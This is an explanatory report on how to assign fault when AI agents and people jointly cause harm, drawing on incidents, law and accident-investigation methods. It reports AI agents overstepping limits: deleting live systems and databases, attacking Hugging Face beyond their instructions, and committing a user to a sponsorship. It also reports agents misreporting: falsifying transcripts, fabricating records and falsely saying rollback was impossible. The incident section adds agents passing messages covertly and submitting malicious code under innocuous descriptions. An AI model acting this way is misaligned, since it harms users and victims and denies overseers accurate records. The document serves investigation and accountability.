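# Assigning Fault When AI Agents and Humans Both Contribute to Harm

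## What assigning fault means when a person and an AI system both contributed

Assigning fault means deciding whose conduct fell below the required standard and helped cause a harm, and how much of that harm each should answer for. Courts and insurers have long done this for drivers, doctors and manufacturers. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a vehicle's controls. Agents make fault harder to assign because one person may set the goal and another may grant the permissions, while the agent picks the action that does the damage, sometimes one that neither person had in mind.

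Something like this happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

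Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

The newspaper and Amazon contradict each other on whether AWS had a second outage. Amazon called the newspaper's claim entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). Their accounts of the December interruption are compatible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a live environment.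 An agent can do that only if someone has given it permission, so the newspaper's sources could describe the act that took the service down while Amazon described the control that should have made it impossible.

But Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That doesn't follow from the access controls, which explain how the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it did. An engineer with the same access could have deleted it too, but Amazon offered no evidence about whether a competent engineer would have.

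It is also unclear who the "user" in "user error" is. It might be the engineer who ran the agent, whoever configured the role, or the managers who had not required a second approval. The answer made little financial difference in this case, since they all worked for Amazon, which had also built the tool. But Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. If a customer had the same outage, calling it "user error" would leave the customer with the loss, while calling it "AI error" would suggest Amazon was responsible.

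### Cause, fault, liability and blame

A cause is anything that helped to bring the harm about. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) deliberately require only that a contributor be *a* cause, not the only one or the most important. They use the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. According to the Financial Times's account, the set for the AWS interruption included at least three conditions: the agent's choice to delete, a role broad enough to allow deletion, and the lack of a second approver. Without the choice or the broad role, the environment would have survived; with a second approver, it probably would have. Each condition is therefore likely to be a but-for cause too, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The two tests give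 different results when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm. If two agents send the same delete command in the same second, neither is a but-for cause, because the other command would have caused the deletion anyway, but both are causes under NESS.

Companies often use the word "cause" more narrowly. In March 2026 Amazon described an outage in its retail business in which an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI". If the engineer would have acted differently without the advice, the advice was a cause on either test. Amazon seems to have meant that the engineer's error and the systems that let it spread should be held responsible, which is a judgment about fault. The wording evidently mattered inside the company too. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this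 coder's entire database* that an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them.

Fault is conduct that fell below the required standard and helped cause the harm. An engineer who approves a change that looks sound given the information available at the time may help cause an outage without being at fault for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm, and it can exist without fault. For example, a hospital owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it may have to pay for harm done by an AI tool even if it chose the tool carefully.

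Moral blame is another kind of fault. Porter and colleagues do not assign it to AI systems, on the ground that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do and so do not act voluntarily. People can deserve blame, or feel it, even where nobody has a claim against them. Nolan describes the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carry out changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased a live database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. The loss was largely his own, so there was hardly anyone to sue him, but he still blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

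People intuitively tend to treat these notions as one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave participants scenarios in which one party, a human or an AI, told the other to generate money, and the other independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever party did the hacking. Newspaper readers who learn that an agent deleted a system will probably judge the agent the same way, and may give too little thought to whoever set its permissions.

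### The usual contributors

Besides the AI agent itself, six kinds of contributor turn up again and again:

- the developer, the company that built the AI model or automated system;
- the deployer, the company or person that puts the system to use and sets its permissions;
- the supervisor, the person who is supposed to watch the system and step in, such as a safety driver or an engineer who approves an agent's actions;
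- the user, who gives the agent its task;
- an outside third party, such as an attacker who plants instructions where the agent will read them;
- the victim, whose own carelessness may have added to the loss.

One person can hold several of these roles. In a case discussed in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), Sebastian Heyneman was the user, the deployer, the only available supervisor and the victim. He asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

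Yao uses the case to argue against treating the agent as a mere tool, which makes the human responsible for everything, and against treating its output as a product, which makes the company responsible for everything. Heyneman controlled the goal, while the agent controlled how to pursue it. For Yao, the question is where the agent departed from what Heyneman had authorized. His instructions may not answer it, since permission for broad outreach can be read to include or exclude what the agent did.

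### Negligence and product defect

To establish negligence, a claimant must prove four elements: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care (duty), the defendant did less than a reasonable person in that position would have done (breach), the breach caused the harm (causation), and the claimant suffered a loss of a kind the law recognizes (damage). Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. Suppose a bookkeeping firm gives an AI agent the power to delete its clients' records without a second approval, and the agent deletes them. The firm owed its clients care, and granting that power without requiring a second approval may well be the breach. Causation then depends on whether a second approver would have stopped the deletion, which is uncertain because reviewers sometimes approve actions without checking them carefully.

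*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* applies these elements to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published it in July 2026. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement as finding it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts "of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

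Much depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Yao observes that no developer can predict which false output a model will produce, and no user can predict the exact steps an agent will take. Other scholars reply that this class of failure is foreseeable even when the particular instance is not. The reply looks right for the AWS case, where a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Yao accepts that foreseeability of the class helps to show someone owed a duty, but adds that a court cannot use it to decide how to split fault between several parties who could all foresee the same thing. The drafters' views do not bind any judge, and the drafters themselves say English courts do not appear to have applied negligence to AI failures yet.

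Liability for a defective product depends on the condition of the product, not on how carefully it was made. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use and any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the defendant may then rebut the presumption. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data outside purely professional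 use, so a business cannot use it to recover a day's trade lost to a cloud outage. The United Kingdom's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is narrower. Whittaker explains that it currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. In England, different rules therefore apply when an agent steers a delivery robot into someone's leg and when an agent deletes someone's family photographs.

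### Where the agent's share goes

An AI agent can be a cause of harm under any of these tests, but nobody can sue it and it has no money to pay damages. No legal system recognizes AI systems as legal persons, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a practical reason for caution about granting them that status: a court cannot jail an AI system or readily enforce a judgment against it.

An employer must often pay for an employee's wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong, but this rule does not extend to a company and its AI agent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. The claimant therefore needs another basis for the claim, such as a careless person or company, a defective product, a contract, or a duty like the hospital's. Where there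 is none, the victim bears the loss. Freshfields quotes the drafters as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls". So an investigator's finding that an agent contributed 60 percent of a harm does not determine who pays. The victim bears that 60 percent unless the developer, the deployer or someone else is liable for it.

Lavy thinks the gap is mostly theoretical, and told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI". That is a good answer to the worry that there will be no defendant, but a weaker one on fault, because a deployer who took every reasonable precaution has not been negligent.

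Several US states have passed laws that deny AI agents legal standing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and describes an Oklahoma bill whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Yao notes that California does not accept an AI's autonomy by itself as a defense.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the opposite proposal, that people deploy their agents through limited-liability entities called "A-corps". It argues that humans cannot perfectly monitor an agent, so making them personally liable can be unfair and ineffective, and that existing doctrines would still reach owners in some cases. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), raises two difficulties for any such scheme. The entities cost almost nothing to create,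 so an owner can spread activity over many of them with hardly any capital in each. When they all run on one model, a single defect can affect all of them at once. The A-corp proposal allows for unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. Whether liability is limited or unlimited, the money would still come from whoever funds the entity.

### Compensation, prevention and punishment

What an inquiry has to prove depends on its purpose. In a compensation claim, a civil court decides who should pay for a loss. Each element of the claim must be more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The court can then split the loss by percentages of fault under comparative negligence.

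An inquiry aimed at prevention looks for changes that would make a repeat less likely, and it doesn't require a culprit. In aviation, international rules make prevention the sole objective of investigations and exclude assigning blame. No courtroom standard of proof applies, and a factor that only may have contributed can justify an easy fix. Amazon's internal review process, called Correction of Error, is also this kind of inquiry. After the December interruption, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems while insisting that AI was not the cause. The Decoder found the new requirement hard to reconcile with simple user error. The requirement does suggest that something beyond one engineer's mistake was involved, but it is poor evidence of negligence, because careful companies also add safeguards after bad luck.

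Whether a person deserves discipline or punishment depends largely on what that person knew and chose. The test in English employment law is whether the employer reasonably believed in the misconduct after a reasonable investigation, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. To discipline the AWS engineer fairly, Amazon would have to establish who granted the broad role and whether the engineer knew how broad it was. It would also have to consider its own pressure on staff to use Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use. The finding that access controls were wrong is enough to justify a new approval rule, but it does not show that the engineer was careless, let alone criminal. Legislators have also begun to worry that guilty people will blame AI. In Kentucky, Representative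 Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

All of these inquiries need the same facts, and the order in which people establish them matters. The evidence comes first, especially the transcript, the stored record of an agent's inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Without a transcript of the December interruption, outsiders cannot check what Kiro did. The next steps are to identify the causes and estimate how much each contributor changed the outcome. That estimate would test Amazon's claim that any tool could have done the same. Judging whether each person and company met the standard of conduct that applied to them comes after the estimate, because carelessness that changed nothing is not fault. The division of the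 loss depends on those judgments. The report comes last and includes enough of the record for someone else to check the result.

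## Securing and checking the evidence

The first people to respond to an incident can destroy evidence while stopping the damage or getting the system running again. Restarting a server may clear its memory, and correcting a permission removes the setting that let the agent act. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal for handling such events, labels the first six hours "Preserve before interpreting", so that the evidence is safe before anyone's favored explanation becomes the official one.

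Much of what can go wrong went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records on OpenAI's premises and wrote the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

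### The first steps, and what delay costs

The first step is to contain the system without destroying its state, by cutting the agent's network access and revoking its credentials, then copying disks and memory before anyone rebuilds anything. OpenAI had a chance to do this before the attack. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory in June and were already leaving messages there. On July 4 their traffic caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. On July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased every message on the earlier board. This was a sensible way to shut the agents out, but making a copy first would have preserved the messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the wipe and had to take OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing.

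Next, someone has to suspend automatic deletion of the logs, copy them to storage the agent cannot reach, and export a list of what each person and agent was allowed to do when the harm occurred. A company has good reason to tighten permissions within hours, and without that list it may be impossible to establish later how broad they were. In the AWS interruption, Amazon's defense rested on a role with "broader permissions than expected", so an export of that role would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

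Delay also gives agents time to alter the record if they are still running. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the machines running Artifactory, and could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copied messages, but could not rule it out.

Logs are also much less useful without times. The transcripts from OpenAI had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. Where they could test the method, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine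 hours off. A 12-second error hardly matters in the history of an attack that lasted days, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute about whether a supervisor had time to stop a deletion.

The third step is to record the exact model version and its configuration, including its standing instructions, tools, time limit, and any filters on what it may do. Once the developer updates or retires the model, nobody outside the company can run the agent that did the harm. The model's public name is not enough, because the same model can run with different filters. About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, but for these tests OpenAI had switched off the filters that would probably have blocked many of the hacking steps. Anyone who tried to reproduce the attack with the public version would be testing a different system.

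The other roughly 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI afterwards deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers, so Wijk and colleagues could read what it had done but could not run new tests on it. They report that the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified vulnerability in each exercise, which bears directly on whether anyone authorized the attack. However, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the specific prompt out of its own report.

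Statements from the people involved come fourth. An engineer who approved a deletion may remember the next morning what was on the screen, but a month later, after talking to colleagues and reading the company's explanation, may sincerely remember something else. It is therefore better to interview people separately, and to show them the transcript only after asking what they knew. They can also supply facts that a reader of the transcripts would probably miss. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught agents to work together in some situations, which may be why so many took assignments from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not follow this up under the agreed scope.

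Investigators can also question the agent, but they should not treat its answers as testimony. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. According to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, the agent then fabricated records and falsely claimed that rollback was impossible. An owner who believed that claim might have given up on recoverable data.

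The last step is to obtain records held by other companies, such as cloud hosts and the victims. These companies delete logs on their own schedules and may have no reason to keep them until somebody asks, but nobody knows whom to ask until they know whose agent it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, Forlini reports, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, so for about a week after the attack it did not know that it needed to protect the transcripts it held.

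OpenAI's records alone could not have covered the whole incident, because the agents worked partly through a customer's test environment at Modal, a cloud provider, and passed some files to each other through outside services. In a forensic analysis of its own evidence, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

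### Who holds the evidence

The developer and the deployer hold most of these records and are also the parties most likely to have to pay. A claimant has to prove the case, so missing evidence usually helps the defendant, whether the defendant hid it or just did not look hard for it.

The plaintiffs in the Benavides case against Tesla were in this position for years. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour with its driver assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Electrek's (2025) account is openly hostile to Tesla but follows the trial transcript. It reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its video and sensor data into a single file, sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. When the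 plaintiffs sought the data, Tesla said it did not have the data.

But the plaintiffs could still access the car's Autopilot computer. To recover its contents, they hired Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who specializes in accident reconstruction, and a hacker known as greentheonly. FlowingData (2025), quoting The Washington Post, reports that within minutes of opening a forensic copy of the computer's contents, the hacker found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Deleting a file often only marks its space for reuse, so the data can survive until the computer writes over it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to the Post, as quoted by Pixel Envy.

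The recovery gave the jury evidence that Tesla had said it could not supply. Hoodline (2026), again relying on the Post, reports that the data and an annotated reconstruction of the crash helped sway the jurors, who put about a third of the fault on Tesla, though nobody can know what they would have decided without that evidence. Tesla's reversal could mean that it had concealed the data or that it had searched badly. Either way, the plaintiffs went without the data until they had a second copy.

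Court orders help, but they don't always produce the data either. In another wrongful death case, Electrek reports, a Florida judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for disregarding two court orders, after the plaintiffs complained that it was withholding data and documents. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, advised letting nobody touch the computer after a serious Tesla crash. He also recommended establishing a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled an item, for the memory card inside the computer, which can hold data going back to the day of purchase. This record makes it harder for the other side to argue that someone tampered with the card.

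Victims of an agent that runs on a developer's servers may have logs from their own systems, as Hugging Face did. But the developer holds the agent's reasoning and the model itself, and outsiders can see them only if a court orders it or the developer agrees.

### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI agreed, within limits, and let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days on site over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

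The investigators gained more access because they kept testing whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this left out, the investigators drew random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for the message board's address. They already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although many transcripts were still missing small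 pieces.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. That is a fair question about causes, but it directs attention to a test that other people had built, while the effectiveness of OpenAI's own safeguards was out of scope. The findings are therefore much more useful for establishing what the agents did than for judging whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

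OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could tell readers if it had removed something important. They stated that it had not, except where they marked a gap. A later case shows why this right is useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident investigation, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment's main conclusions. Readers can't check that evidence, but because of the disclosure they know how much they are taking on trust.

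Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They report that these analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

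The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. An investigator therefore needs to compare a transcript with logs that the agent could not alter, such as network records or a cloud provider's logs. An action in the transcript that left no trace in the network records may never have happened, and if the network records contain traffic that matches nothing in the transcript, part of the transcript may be missing or false. The message board was useful for the second check, but it was not fully independent, because the agents wrote to it and may have been able to edit it.

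Critics thought the terms were too generous to OpenAI. Ottenheimer (2026) objected in *METR DFIR Role*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, that the investigators had worked on OpenAI's premises with datasets OpenAI had assembled, and that OpenAI could redact the result and comment on its tone. Ottenheimer also wrote that policymakers "received a claim and no artifact to replay". The investigators reported most of these facts themselves, so the disagreement is about how far to trust the findings. The complaint about datasets was strong for the first 285 transcripts but is weaker for the final set, because of the tracing test. The complaint about replay still stands, because outsiders have neither the transcripts nor the main model.

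The investigators also admit that a concern unrelated to any contractual requirement affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A court-appointed expert would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

### What an independent investigation should answer

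Shortly before the OpenAI investigation began, METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should cover. The table compares the scope of the OpenAI investigation with those questions, as The Decoder summarizes them, and with one more that Wijk and colleagues mention.

| METR's question | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved? | Covered |
| Under what conditions did the incident occur? | Partly covered, through the instructions and the role of ExploitGym |
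| What safeguards were active? | Noted in part; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| How did the agent's reasoning evolve? | Covered |
| Did the agent actively try to deceive people? | Covered |
| Did different instances of the model collude? | Covered |
| Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Was the behavior part of a broader pattern? | Out of scope |
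| Did particular training runs reinforce the behavior? | Out of scope |
| Did the behavior emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | Out of scope |
| Would the developer's planned fixes address the root causes? | Out of scope |

Answering all of these questions requires more access than OpenAI gave. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see their effect. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry can establish basic facts sooner.

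METR's questions are mostly about why an agent misbehaved. To assign fault, investigators also have to ask what the people around it knew, and when. On July 7, three days after the Artifactory outage, OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the runs that followed. OpenAI has since conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. To judge whether OpenAI was careless given what it knew at the time, an investigator would need to know who approved the restart and what they had been told about the agents' earlier break-in.

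## Finding the causes with the methods of accident investigators

Once investigators have secured the evidence, they put the events in order and identify those that affected the outcome. They then ask why nobody prevented those events. Transport safety agencies have worked this way for decades, and one has applied the approach in detail to a death involving an automated system and the person supervising it.

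On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates such accidents to prevent more of them. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and a driver-facing camera.

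### The last six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other" and predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
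| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the SUV's path; holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
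| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet the software kept treating her as a new object and predicting that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never did so with Herzberg.

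Two kinds of emergency braking could have helped, but Uber had limited one and switched off the other. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently, so they programmed the system to wait one second before any hard braking, so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver when that second began. If it could no longer avoid a collision when the second ended, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

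The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the braking conflict, and both systems now run together.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet through which drivers communicated with the system, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

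### From the timeline to a probable cause

The timeline contains many things that went wrong but doesn't show which of them caused the death. The NTSB first ruled out some possible causes. It found that Vasquez had the right license and training, that she was not tired or impaired, and that the SUV had no mechanical defects. The finding on impairment has the weakest support, because nobody tested Vasquez for drugs, even though Uber's policy required a test after a crash. However, a police specialist examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

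Next, investigators asked what would have happened if particular things had gone differently. They assumed that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the SUV left a curve, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact. They calculated that this driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That limit seems too strict, because at the deceleration police measured on that road, a vehicle traveling at 44 miles per hour stops in about 70 feet, so the driver could have waited roughly 2.7 seconds before braking. The extra time strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

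Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

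The investigators then asked why Vasquez was not watching the road and why so much depended on her. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the videos, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

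Herzberg had crossed about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, where Arizona law required her to give way. She should have been able to see the headlights. Her blood methamphetamine level strongly indicated impairment, though the NTSB said only that the drug had "possibly" affected her judgment. Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested automated vehicles with a person inside.

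The NTSB drew 19 findings from all this and then stated the cause. The probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight also contributed.

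That statement omits the software's repeated misclassification. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system is bound to make mistakes, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it. This reasoning carries over well to AI agents. If a deployer knows that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong thing, the lack of a safeguard explains the resulting harm better than the agent's mistake does. The reasoning works less well for an agent sold as reliable, because customers have less reason to add their own safeguards.

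### Four levels of human failure

Investigators can make the move outward from the driver more systematic with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation. It has four levels, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. An investigator starts with the act closest to the harm and asks at each level what made the failure below it more likely. In Tempe this would go roughly as follows:

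1. **Unsafe acts.** The investigator decides whether the person made an error, such as a slip or a misjudgment, or broke a rule. Vasquez broke Uber's rule against using a phone.
2. **Preconditions for unsafe acts.** These include the person's state of mind and surroundings. Vasquez was alone in the vehicle and had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which would make anyone less watchful.
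3. **Unsafe supervision.** In HFACS this means the managers above the driver, not the driver's own supervision of the vehicle. Uber's managers rarely checked the videos.
4. **Organizational influences.** Uber had no safety plan and had removed the second person from its vehicles.

HFACS is useful for assigning fault because it separates errors from violations. A driver who misjudges a shadow and a driver who watches television may both fail to brake, but most people would blame them differently. However, the levels of HFACS describe people, so an investigator can include the automated driving system only at the second level, as part of Vasquez's surroundings, even though it was steering. Similarly, an investigator of the AWS interruption would have to start with what the engineer did and treat Kiro's decision to delete the environment as a working condition.

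### Asking why each decision made sense

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that handles software more naturally, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It applies her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), to a particular accident. In STAMP, an accident happens because people or machines failed to enforce a safety constraint, a limit the system has to stay within to be safe. Anyone or anything that is supposed to keep a process within its limits is called a controller, so a driver, a regulator and a piece of software can all be controllers.

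MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* describes the steps of an investigation. The investigator names the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, then describes the physical events. The investigator next examines whoever directly controlled the physical process, then whoever controlled that controller, and continues as long as each addition helps explain a failure already found. For every controller, the investigator records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context, and the flaws in its process model (its understanding of the situation). Finally, the investigator looks at how the controllers communicated and how their arrangement had changed over time, and recommends improvements.

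The constraint in Tempe might be that a test vehicle must not hit a person its sensors can detect. Applying CAST to the NTSB's facts gives something like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | Detect people and avoid them | Held off braking, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Its model had Herzberg standing still or moving along another lane; its designers feared false alarms |
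| Safety driver | Watch the road and take over | Watched a phone | Dozens of uneventful trips; little sign that anyone was checking |
| Uber's managers | Keep testing safe | Removed the second person; rarely checked videos | They thought the new tablet had made the job simple enough for one person |
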